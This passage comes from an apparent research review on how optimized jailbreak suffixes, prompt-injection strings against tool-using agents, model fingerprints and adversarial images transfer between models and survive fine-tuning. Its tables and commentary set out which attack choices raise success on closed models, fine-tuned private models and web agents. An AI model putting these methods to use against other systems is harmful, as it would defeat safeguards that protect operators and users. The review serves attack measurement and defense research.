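Picking the best suffix matters even more. Zou and colleagues reported the better of two suffixes or the combined success of four strings, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) used GCG to make 50 suffixes on each of five open models, one for each of 50 harmful requests. When they tried each Llama 3 suffix on Mistral v0.2 with the request it was made for, 12% succeeded. Adding the best of the 50 suffixes to every request raised success to 84%. For suffixes from Llama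 2 tried on GPT-3.5, the same change raised success from 2% to 50%.

These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose and scored the suffix on the same 50 requests. Selection also helped little on Llama 2 and Llama 3, where the best of 50 suffixes from any other model succeeded on at most 4% of requests. This matches what Meade and colleagues found, though the two studies report their results very differently.

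The choice of judge can shift a measured success rate by 15 points. Huang and colleagues used two classifiers to score their attack on 200 harmful requests. On GPT-4o mini, the first classifier gave a success rate of 58% and the second gave 73%. On GPT-4, the first gave the higher rate, 32% against 26%, so no fixed correction would make the two comparable. Both are probably stricter than the test Zou and colleagues used, which looked for stock refusal phrases. Huang and colleagues found that matching phrases often overestimates success.

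The test conditions differed too. In the 2023 collection, 25 requests contain the word "bomb", so a suffix optimized on a random sample may have been tested on near-copies of the same requests. Meade and colleagues used a more varied selection. Safety instructions placed before the conversation also have a large effect. In one case Huang and colleagues describe, removing them raised an attack's success rate from 0% to 32%.

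A longer search can make a suffix less likely to transfer. Zou and colleagues found that success on closed models rose during the first half of a search and then fell, while the suffix kept improving slightly on its source models. They attributed the decline to overfitting. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, describes a similar effect when suffixes are reused on other requests. On Mistral-7B, suffixes that scored poorly in the search worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those that scored well.

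Meade and colleagues ran their searches more than three times as long on average as the 2023 searches, which may have reduced transfer. The longer searches can't explain their results on Llama 2, because their repeat of the 2023 experiment used the shorter search and still found no transfer to that model.

### Later closed models

The strongest evidence against the pessimistic view also comes from Huang and colleagues. They changed the goal of the search and ran it only on Llama 3 8B, not on the closed models. They chose the string that worked best on 50 requests and tested it on 50 new ones. One version of the attack produced an unreadable suffix, as GCG does, while the other refined a readable template that a person had written. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded, including any that would have succeeded without the attack.

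| Target | Standard GCG suffix | New search, unreadable suffix | New search, readable template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 86 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 30 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 22 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 22 | 76 |

The readable template also worked on models that reason at length before they answer. It succeeded on 48% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview, 54% to o1-mini, 66% to o3-mini and 90% to DeepSeek's reasoning model. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures don't describe current models.

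The headline result of 76% on GPT-4o used the readable template, and much of it came from the human-written starting text, since a standard search from a similar template already reached 56%. Readable prompts raise different questions and have their own section. Unreadable suffixes succeeded on 11 of 50 requests (22%) on GPT-4o, and this is the figure to compare with earlier work. An earlier version of the paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, also reports 22% for GPT-4o but gives 36% for GPT-4 instead of 30%.

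Even so, a single suffix found on a small open model worked on about a fifth of requests to another developer's much larger one. An unreadable suffix from Llama 3 also worked on 90% of requests to a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained to resist jailbreaks. A model that resists standard GCG suffixes may therefore still be vulnerable to suffixes from a better search. Llama 2 was again the exception. Only 8% of Huang and colleagues' improved suffixes worked on it when each was tried with the request it was made for.

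### Injections against agents

The studies described so far tested chatbots that answer a single request. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested agents, language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. They used prompt injection, planting a command in material that the agent would read, and ran GCG to optimize a string of tokens on either side of the command. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the command. A program checked this by inspecting the mailbox or account afterward, so the result did not depend on a judge's interpretation of the agent's answer.

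The source was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers made some strings for one task and universal ones for many tasks. They then took strings that had worked on the source and tried them on seven other models without further search. The table gives each success rate in percent and as a share of the rate on the source.

| Target | One-task strings | Share of source | Universal strings | Share of source |
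|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 100 | 47.5 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 40 | 36.0 | 76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 40 | 29.6 | 62 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7 | 35 | 22.3 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 3 | 7.7 | 16 |

On the remaining three models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds of string succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials.

Universal strings had a lower success rate than one-task strings on the source model but a higher one on every target in the table. On Qwen3-32B they kept about three quarters of their success, while one-task strings kept two fifths. This is probably because a string tuned to one task can exploit details of how the source model handles that task, which another model may not share. A string that has to work on many tasks can't depend on such details as much. For someone moving to a larger model in the same family, an old universal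 string is therefore a greater worry than an old one-task string.

Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in design and training are the main barrier to transfer outside the family. Size doesn't explain the poor transfer, because the strings kept 40% and 62% of their success on Qwen3-235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source. Hofer and colleagues also cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model.

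The shares in the table are not retention figures, because they don't subtract the rate at which the plain command works without an optimized string. On the source model, the command alone succeeded in about 25% of trials in an office messaging setting, 20% in a banking setting, and almost none in the other two, an average of about 11%. If the plain command worked equally often on Qwen3-32B, retention would be about 27% for one-task strings and 68% for universal ones, a wider gap than in the table. The actual baselines for the tasks in this test could be different.

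Testing only strings that had worked on the source also affects the comparison. Across all 80 combinations of task and command in the main experiment, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B in only 23% to 24% of trials. The higher source rates in the table cover only strings that had already passed a check on the source. Selecting strings this way is a sensible way to measure transfer, and it may help explain why these strings worked within the Qwen family while Meade and colleagues saw failures within Llama 2. But some strings may have passed the check by luck, in which case part of their apparent loss on other models would also appear if they were retested on the source.

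The rates on the closed models are low partly because those models are hard to attack by any method. When the researchers used a different search to write readable injections against GPT-5 directly, fewer than 5% of trials succeeded. Using a single small source model may have lowered the rates further. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that a search on several models at once might find strings that transfer better.

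These results conflict less with those of Huang and colleagues than they first appear to, because standard GCG transferred poorly in both cases. Suffixes from Llama 3 succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-4o, and strings from Qwen3-4B succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials on GPT-5. The high success rates on closed models came from changing the search or using a readable template. Hofer and colleagues tried neither in their transfer test, so it doesn't show how well a stronger string from an open model would work against GPT-5.

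### What predicts transfer

Some suffixes work on many requests and models, while others made in the same way work on almost none. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the difference inside the models. They relied on an earlier finding that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. To find this direction, researchers take the average activation for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

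$$r = \bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding $r$ to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. Let $a$ be the activation for a request alone and $a'$ the activation once the suffix is attached. Ball and colleagues measured three properties:

- Refusal connectivity, $a\cdot r$, is how strongly the request alone points in the refusal direction.
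- Suffix push, $a\cdot r - a'\cdot r$, is how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift is the size of the change from $a$ to $a'$ at right angles to $r$.

They made 10,000 suffixes on each of four small or medium-sized open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for and used a regression to see how well the three properties predicted success. Together the properties accounted for 69% of the variation in the log-odds of success on Qwen 2.5, 59% on Llama 2, about 50% on Vicuna and 19% on Llama 3.2.

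The paper compares the sizes of the three properties' effects but doesn't divide the percentages among them. Suffix push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. When the other properties were average, a suffix with a push one standard deviation above average had about 21 times the odds of success on Qwen 2.5, which would turn a 5% chance into slightly more than 50%. On Llama 3.2 the odds rose about threefold, which would turn 5% into 13%. Orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which helped the attack on two models and hindered it on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for less than 5% of the variation on every model.

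Transfer was harder to predict across families. For suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen 2.5, the three properties accounted for 35% of the variation. In the other direction they accounted for 4%, and none had a statistically significant effect. Few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama 3.2, so the regression had few successes to fit. Ball and colleagues tested only this pair of models, but the imbalance is consistent with the other studies, in which some targets resisted suffixes from almost every source.

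To test whether these properties cause transfer or only correlate with it, the researchers also reworded requests to change their refusal connectivity. Rewordings with higher connectivity were harder to attack, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.18 on Llama 3.2 and −0.08 on Qwen 2.5. Connectivity explained at most about 3% of the variation between rewordings.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied an earlier step in the model's processing. A few fixed tokens between the user's text and the model's answer mark where the answer begins. Attention, the part of the network that passes information between tokens, brings information from the rest of the prompt into these tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to them, nearly all the previously successful attacks failed.

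They then measured how much of the information came from the suffix. Let $Y$ be the total that attention adds to the final token at one layer, and $Y_{\text{suffix}}$ the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

$$D = \frac{Y_{\text{suffix}}\cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The values for all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1, so a suffix with high dominance leaves only a small share of the total for the harmful request. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including jailbreaks written by people. High dominance may also explain why a strong suffix moves a model away from refusal, since little information about the harmful request reaches the point where the answer begins.

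Dominance also helps distinguish universal suffixes from narrow ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues made each suffix for a single request, then tested it on 741 harmful requests. On Gemma 2, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The rank correlation between a suffix's dominance and the share of requests it worked on was 0.55 on Gemma 2 and 0.62 on Qwen 2.5, each measured at the layer where the link was strongest. Squaring these correlations suggests that dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank on Gemma 2 and 38% on Qwen 2.5.

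A defense based on this finding gives stronger evidence of cause. It weakens the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the last tokens. On sets of prompts where 60% of attacks had originally succeeded, the defense cut the success rate to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while lowering scores on ordinary tasks by about two points at most. The same weakness therefore exists in models from three developers.

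A shared weakness could explain why some suffixes transfer between families, and why universal strings kept more of their success in the agent study. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test either explanation, because they made separate suffixes for each model and measured success across requests to that same model. To check whether dominance predicts transfer, researchers would need to measure it for the same suffix on both the source and target models. This would work only on open models, because the calculation requires access to activations.

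## Optimized strings after fine-tuning of the same model

A string optimized on one model usually loses most of its effect on another developer's model. A fine-tuned version of the same model differs less from the original. Many companies fine-tune a released chat model on their own data and offer the result as a private service. An attacker can't see the private model's weights, but can download the released model and optimize strings on it. The attack then depends on how many of those strings still work after fine-tuning.

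### Eight chat models and their descendants

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this with eight released chat models. They fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming and one of mathematics. The training was light, a single pass over 8,000 to 80,000 examples, and did not noticeably weaken the models' refusals. Without an attack, both the released models and their fine-tuned versions complied with almost none of the harmful requests.

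The researchers then ran GCG on each released model for 100 harmful requests and tried the resulting strings on its descendants. For comparison, they ran GCG directly on every descendant, which an outside attacker could not do. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the five descendants. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Released model | Strings on the released model | Same strings on descendants | New search on descendants | Carried over as share of new search | Approximate retention |
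|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 24.4 | 47.4 | 51 | 54 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 32 | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 12.4 | 34.8 | 36 | 36 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43 | 17.2 | 43.8 | 39 | 40 |
| Qwen 7B | 48 | 17.8 | 48.4 | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 51 | 56 |
| Gemma 7B | 64 | 24.4 | 65.0 | 38 | 38 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72 | 39.6 | 70.2 | 56 | 55 |

Carried-over strings did about a third to a little over half as well as a new search. This ratio shows how much success an attacker loses by not having the private weights. Because the new search produced different strings, dividing by the success rate on the released model comes closer to measuring retention, and gives 36% to 56%. The baselines are so low that subtracting them would change little. This measure still differs from strict retention because Tan and colleagues counted a carried-over string only if it had also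 worked on the released model, which leaves out strings that failed there but worked on a descendant. Two other collections of harmful requests gave a range of 30% to 63%.

Fine-tuning disabled roughly half or more of the working strings, but it did not make the models harder to attack. A new search succeeded about as often on the fine-tuned models as on the released ones.

The subject and size of the dataset made little difference. Across the models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B, the success rate of carried-over strings ranged from 21% to 27%. The rate was 25% after training on 8,000 mathematics problems and 27% after training on 80,000 programming examples.

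Readable jailbreaks survived fine-tuning somewhat better. AutoDAN, which searches by mutating readable prompts, had a retention of 34% to 79% by the same calculation, higher than GCG's on seven of the eight models. But AutoDAN seldom worked on the two Llama 2 models in the first place, so its retention there means little.

### Predicting which strings survive

Tan and colleagues next tested whether the released model's activations could predict which strings would carry over to its descendants. They made GCG strings for 400 requests, recorded the activations each string produced in the released model, and noted which strings worked on both that model and a given descendant. They used the results from some descendants to train a linear classifier, which predicts from a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. They then tested it on a descendant that was not used in training.

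For Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose with depth and stayed at about 75% or better from roughly the fifteenth layer onward. Accuracy held up even when the unseen descendant was the only one trained on mathematics. The other released models showed a similar pattern.

How good 75% accuracy is depends on the mix of strings in the test set. Only about a quarter of the GCG strings carried over to the descendants of Llama 2 7B, so if the test set had the same mix, a classifier that always predicted failure would also be right about 75% of the time. In a companion experiment the researchers balanced the test set, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, and they presumably did so here too. The paper also counts a string that never worked on the released model as one that did not carry over, so part of the accuracy may come from recognizing strings that were weak from the start.

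The researchers found stronger evidence that the signal is real when they selected strings for it. Average success on the descendants rose to between 63% and 89%, depending on the model. The selected strings also worked more often on the released models, at 82% to 100%, so their retention was between 67% and 89%. Part of the gain came from a different search method. With a search similar to GCG's, selected strings averaged 57% on the descendants of Llama 2 7B, still more than twice the 24% for ordinary GCG strings.

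The paper's explanation is that safety training uses a limited set of directions in a model's activations, which ordinary fine-tuning leaves largely in place. A string that pushes the activations far enough along those directions should then also work on the model's fine-tuned descendants. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that the best strings move a model away from refusal, and may also explain why soft prompts kept working on lightly fine-tuned checkpoints.

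### Other training methods and the wrong source

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training a set of added ones, in this case about 0.06% as many. The selected strings worked at least as well on LoRA descendants as on fully fine-tuned ones. Quantizing the descendants, which a later section covers, also did little to stop the strings from working.

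Preference training had more effect. Tan and colleagues applied it to descendants they had already fine-tuned on general instructions, and success fell by 5 to 13 percentage points. On the DeepSeek descendant, for example, it fell from 83% to 70%. In a separate test, they added 1,000 examples of refused harmful requests to the fine-tuning data, which lowered success by 3 to 20 points. All these figures are for selected strings. Plain fine-tuning had already reduced the success of ordinary GCG strings much more, and the paper does not report results for them after preference training.

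An attacker also has to know, or guess, which released model a private one came from. The researchers tried GCG strings from several released models on each group of descendants, and strings from the group's own source worked best. Strings optimized jointly on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna succeeded in 40.2% of trials on the descendants of Llama 2 7B, but in only 0.6% to 21.8% on the other seven groups. The lowest figure was for the descendants of Llama 2 13B, which has the same developer as Llama 2 7B but separately trained weights.

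The joint strings also did much better on the descendants of Llama 2 7B than strings optimized on that model alone (40.2% against 24.4%). The version of Vicuna in this test was fine-tuned from Llama 2, so the search had to find strings that worked on two related models, and such strings seem more likely to work on a third.

The selected strings depended less on being optimized on the model the target was fine-tuned from. Many mismatched pairs still had success rates above 60%, although strings from Llama 2 13B averaged only about 37% on other models' descendants. Keeping the source model secret would therefore protect a company fairly well against ordinary GCG strings but much less against stronger ones.

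Tan and colleagues proposed a defense for companies that fine-tune released models. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly rearranges and rescales the model's weights without changing its output for any input. In their test, the selected strings' success rate then fell to between 16% and 34%, while performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

The paper attributes this to the change in the model's internal representation. That can't be the whole explanation, because before fine-tuning the rescaled model still responds to every string as the original did. The protection must arise during fine-tuning, when the same training steps affect the rescaled weights differently. If the result holds up, whether a string keeps working depends on how training changes the weights as well as on the amount of training.

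### Strings that identify a model

Jailbreak tests are imperfect evidence of whether an optimized string survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can make a model more or less willing to refuse, which changes the success rate even if the model responds to the string exactly as before. Fingerprints avoid this problem. A fingerprint is an optimized string that makes one model give an odd but harmless answer, chosen in advance. A developer who suspects that a service runs on its model without permission can send the string and check the reply. The fingerprint has to survive fine-tuning to catch a fine-tuned copy, and it has to fail on every unrelated model so that the developer doesn't accuse the wrong company.

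*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use GCG for this purpose. The researchers asked a model for a random number and optimized a suffix that made it give a particular one. With four-digit numbers, the suffixes produced the chosen number 95.2% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat, 97% on Vicuna and 100% on Guanaco. Other models gave the same number at most 0.2% of the time. Suffixes that worked on the 7B version of a model never worked on its 13B version.

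Gubri and colleagues aimed for this precision. They searched for longer than Zou and colleagues had, expecting the suffixes to overfit to one model. They also banned words that could hint at the number, since any capable model might respond to such hints. For Llama 2, the false positive rate was 0.13% with the ban and 3.82% without it. Some apparent transfer between models may therefore come from models processing clues in the string as they would in ordinary text.

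TRAP was designed to recognize an exact model, and its original tests did not include fine-tuned copies. Even without fine-tuning, its suffixes worked less often when the output was highly random, though they worked at least 81% of the time at ordinary levels of randomness. Some system prompts, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation, also made the suffixes unreliable. An operator could block the suffixes with a filter for unnatural-looking text.

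Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProFLingo*, used optimized prefixes to detect whether one model had been fine-tuned from another. They wrote 50 simple questions with wrong target answers, such as that the sun rises in the north, and optimized a prefix for each. On Llama 2 7B, the prefixes produced the wrong answer 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the text around the question. They worked 18% to 58% of the time on eight models fine-tuned from it, mostly by other people, and at most 4% of the time on eight unrelated models. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the rates were 14% to 32% on fine-tuned models and at most 4% on unrelated ones. A cutoff of 5% would have identified all 16 fine-tuned models without flagging any unrelated ones.

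Ordinary GCG strings worked about as well on the Llama 2 descendants, at 20% to 68%, but they also worked up to 16% of the time on unrelated models. ProFLingo's prefixes avoid whole words, which again suggests that readable hints account for some transfer. The rates on descendants are slightly inflated because Jin and colleagues gave models with random output three attempts at each question.

The models fine-tuned from Llama 2 thus kept roughly a fifth to three fifths of the effect. This range overlaps with the one for jailbreaks, even though no refusal was involved. A change in how readily the model refuses is therefore unlikely to be the only reason jailbreak strings stop working after fine-tuning.

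ProFLingo also shows that optimized strings work less often as the model is trained further. Most of the decline comes early, but some of the effect lasts until training becomes very extensive. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with settings chosen to change the weights a lot, and tested it along the way. The success rate fell from 96% to 62% after only 800 examples, but the decline slowed after about 40,000. The lowest rate in the run of 240,000 examples was 24%. The rate was 18% on Meta's own chat version, which probably had much more intensive training. It was 6%, barely above the rate for unrelated models, on CodeLlama, which Meta reportedly built from Llama 2 with more than 500 billion further tokens of training.

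Prefixes made on Mistral 7B v0.1 worked 70% of the time on Mistral 7B v0.2, a later version from the same developer, which was more often than on any of the fine-tuned models. Jin and colleagues did not count v0.2 as a descendant of v0.1 and suggested that the prefixes still worked because the two versions had similar training, design or data.

### Why some fingerprints last longer

According to *SRAF* (2025), a fingerprint tuned on one model and one question tends to overfit and become fragile when the weights change. To address this, the paper's method optimizes each string on the original model and several altered copies at once. Adding Vicuna to the search similarly helped jailbreak strings keep working on Llama 2 descendants. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another successor, LLMPrint, which relies on consistent preferences between tokens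 and is meant to withstand fine-tuning and quantization.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, changed the string's target from a number or phrase to a multiple-choice answer. Their method, TCF, optimizes a prefix that moves the model from its usual answer to one it would almost never pick. The descendant only has to choose the same letter. Each fingerprint consists of 20 questions, and the score is the share on which the model picks the target letter.

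Wu and colleagues also explained when a string should survive. Let $p$ be the probability that the source model gives the target answer when the string is present, and let $L$ be its log-odds:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by no more than $\varepsilon$, the descendant gives the target answer with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(L-\varepsilon)}}$$

In one set of their measurements, an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.97 covered 90% of the combinations of descendant and string. A string that works 95% of the time on the source has an $L$ of 2.94, which guarantees a success rate of only about 49% on the descendant. Guaranteeing 90% would require an $L$ of 5.17, or a success rate of 99.4% on the source. Two strings that both work in a single test can therefore have very different chances of working on the descendant. This may also partly explain why some jailbreak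 strings survive light fine-tuning and others don't, though Tan and colleagues did not measure these margins.

Wu and colleagues stop the search for a fingerprint as soon as a prefix passes a set margin, because the strongest prefixes also began to work on unrelated models.

They compared TCF with the two older methods on descendants published by other people. The table gives average success rates in percent for two of the source models, Mistral 7B v0.3 with 16 descendants and Qwen3 1.7B with nine. The averages for the older methods and the retention figures are calculated from the paper's results for individual models, using the average on unrelated models as a proxy for the baseline.

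| Source model | Fingerprint | Source | Descendants | Unrelated models | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | TRAP | 25 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | ProFLingo | 66 | 24 | 7 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | TCF | 60 | 43 | 16 | 61 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | TRAP | 92 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | ProFLingo | 20 | 17 | 5 | 78 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | TCF | 100 | 68 | 10 | 65 |

TRAP's suffixes retained only 4% of their effect on the Mistral descendants, and 15 of the 16 models never gave the chosen number. TCF retained 61% with the same source and descendants. Retention depended on what the string had to achieve and how the researchers had searched for it, so no single survival rate applies to all optimized strings after fine-tuning. ProFLingo's 78% retention on Qwen3 is unreliable because its prefixes worked only 20% of the time on the source model.

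On some source models, descendants scored so low that they are hard to distinguish from unrelated models. On Mistral, every descendant scored at least 25% with TCF and every unrelated model at most 20%, a gap of one question out of 20. On Llama 3 8B, a cutoff of 40% would identify 11 of the 13 descendants with no false positives. It would miss a version fine-tuned for Italian and a pruned version, in which half the weights had been set to zero to save computation. Such cutoffs are also easier to choose after seeing the scores than before.

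Wu and colleagues measure accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen descendant of the source model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. Guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy across four source models was 98.6% for TCF, 88.8% for ProFLingo and 79.3% for TRAP.

A fingerprint can even carry over to a model with different weights. In another test, Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on 2,472 of Mistral's answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The training raised the share of unrelated models it outscored on Mistral's TCF fingerprint from about 31% to 88%, although none of the training questions contained an optimized prefix. Angell and colleagues had found that imitation had the same effect on jailbreaks. However, the Llama 2 model may only have learned to answer multiple-choice questions the way Mistral does, since neither TRAP nor ProFLingo detected the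 link.

In all of these tests, nobody was trying to remove the fingerprint. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, designed attacks that a dishonest operator could use against ten recent fingerprinting schemes. The attacks completely bypassed all ten while keeping the model useful to customers.

Wu and colleagues later tested TCF against one such attack, in which the operator obtains half the secret strings and trains the model to ignore them. With enough training, the leaked strings stopped working altogether, but the strings the operator had not seen often still worked. In a version of TCF that scatters each string across eight places in the question, the unseen strings worked at least 80% of the time. A developer who trains a model against known jailbreak strings may likewise leave many others working.

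## Adversarial images across families and after further training

Jailbreak strings often keep a third to a half of their effect after light fine-tuning of their source model. The evidence on images is more mixed. In a large 2024 test, jailbreak images lost most of their effect after further training and had almost none on unrelated models. In an October 2026 study of web agents, images kept nearly all their effect on related models. Images that only change what a model recognizes in them, without making it misbehave, now also work on closed models from several developers.

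### Jailbreak images in 2024

Schaeffer and colleagues used more than 40 open vision-language models. They built 18 of them by joining six language models to three kinds of vision encoder, so they could compare models that shared one part but not the other. They optimized images on 30 models, one at a time, and tried each image on the others. Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus scored the answers on whether they were both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim, so nonsense did not count as success.

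Every image worked on its source model, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. The images had little or no effect on other models. Results were no better when the two models shared a vision encoder or language model, and the choice of harmful requests and starting picture made no difference either.

Optimizing an image on several models at once did not make it work on other models, although this approach often helps with strings and with image classifiers. The researchers optimized one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, on requests the search had not used, but no model outside the group.

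Optimizing one image to jailbreak eight models took about as many steps as optimizing one to jailbreak a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images give the search too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ possible forms, while one of their images has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. With so many options, the search may find an image that exploits a separate quirk in each of the eight models rather than a weakness they share.

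The researchers left open the possibility that transferable jailbreak images exist. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches and said that a different search might have given different results. The image classifier results support this caution, since newer attacks transferred several times as often as a basic one.

Some other studies have reported transfer between open models, but their measurements are hard to compare. In 2024, Niu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal as a success and gave no baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues sent the request from that paper's example of a successful transfer to the same model without any image and got a nearly identical answer.

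Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, report success rates of up to 64.18% for images optimized on MiniGPT-4 and tried on other models. The study used three open models from 2023. Given an unaltered picture, these models gave harmful answers to between 5% and 50% of requests, depending on the model and the type of harm, so a large part of the 64.18% may be harmful answers they would have given without the optimized image. Two of the three, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, are built on the same language model, so the result provides little evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

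### Further training of the same model

Schaeffer and colleagues then investigated when an image would keep working. They changed one detail of a model's training at a time and kept its vision encoder, language model and design the same. The scores below are approximate percentages. The retention figures are calculated from them, assuming the source model had the same baseline as the changed model.

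| Difference from the source model | Score without the image | Score with the image | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (source) | 15 to 30 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Extra training data | 15 | 40 to 60 | 34 to 62 |
| Three passes over the training data instead of one | 30 | 40 | 17 |
| Training in two stages instead of one | not stated | no transfer | about 0 |

The source model and the three models with extra data all started from the same weights. The source then trained on one dataset, and the other three trained on that dataset plus one or two more, so these three were not later versions of the source.

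The test with more passes is closer to an ordinary update, because the researchers tried the image on later checkpoints of the source model. The image worked best on the checkpoints at 1.25 and 1.5 passes, less well at two and worst at three, where it raised the score by only about 10 points. The later checkpoints had seen no new data, so further training on the same examples can be enough to weaken an image's effect.

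Changing the number of training stages had the largest effect. Some developers train only the projector first and then train it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image optimized on a one-stage model had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, although both started from identical weights. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way image information enters the language model is critical to transfer, which fits the later theory that each model's projector encodes images in a way specific to that model.

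The researchers also showed that an attacker could overcome some of these losses by optimizing images on several models. They took nine of these closely related models, held one out as the target, and optimized images on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved as they used more models, and images optimized on all eight scored close to the maximum on the target. The exception was again the two-stage model, on which even an image optimized on the eight others had no effect. A developer who publishes many close variants of a model may therefore make it easier to attack a private one.

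### Images that redirect web agents

The more recent study, *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested attacks on web agents, which are programs that use a vision-language model to operate a browser. The agent sends the model a screenshot and a list of labeled items on the page, and the model replies with a command such as "click item 3". The study assumed that an attacker controls one picture on the page, such as a product photo, and wants the agent to click that product instead of others that also suit the user's request.

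On the source models, the images succeeded in an average of 91.9% of trials. The researchers counted a success only when the browser carried out the click. They used only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item when shown the unaltered picture, so the baseline success rate is close to zero.

They then tried finished images on other models. They also measured how probable each model considered the attacker's command. If the command consists of $K$ tokens, $t_1$ to $t_K$, their measure is the average negative log-likelihood:

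$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln P(t_k)$$

A lower value means that the model assigns the command a higher probability. The last two columns show $e^{-\text{NLL}}$, a typical probability per token, in percent.

| Source | Target | Success rate | Token probability, unaltered picture | Token probability, altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Related models* | | | | |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5 | 29 | 89 |
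| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3 | 27 | 86 |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3 | 11 | 81 |
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5 | 18 | 89 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | VILA | 82.0 | 46 | 84 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2 | 59 | 83 |
| *Other families* | | | | |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA 1.6 | 15.0 | 28 | 48 |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA 1.5 | 4.5 | 28 | 41 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8 | 27 | 68 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6 | 37 | 59 |

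The adversarial images succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on related models but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on other families. The success rate was 88.3% from Phi-3 Vision to Phi-3.5 Vision, the pair most like an ordinary version upgrade, so most of the old images would still work after the switch.

The attacker's command became more probable on every model, including those that seldom carried it out. An agent acts on the option its model gives the highest probability, so a more probable command can still lose to another. If the attacker's product rises from 28% to 41% while another product is at 50%, the agent still clicks the other one. The average probability across the command also includes parts that are the same for any product, such as the word for "click", so it can be high even when a different item is more probable.

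The likelihood figures suggest that an image can influence another family's model without controlling it. But the comparison was with an unaltered picture, not a randomly altered one, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the model's first choice. The success rates, though low, may partly reflect the same effect. In one set of tasks, four products on the page suited the user's request, so an agent that abandoned its first choice and picked one of the other three at random would choose the attacker's product a third of the time. Han and colleagues conclude that transfer between families does not give an attacker reliable control.

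### Why the two studies disagree

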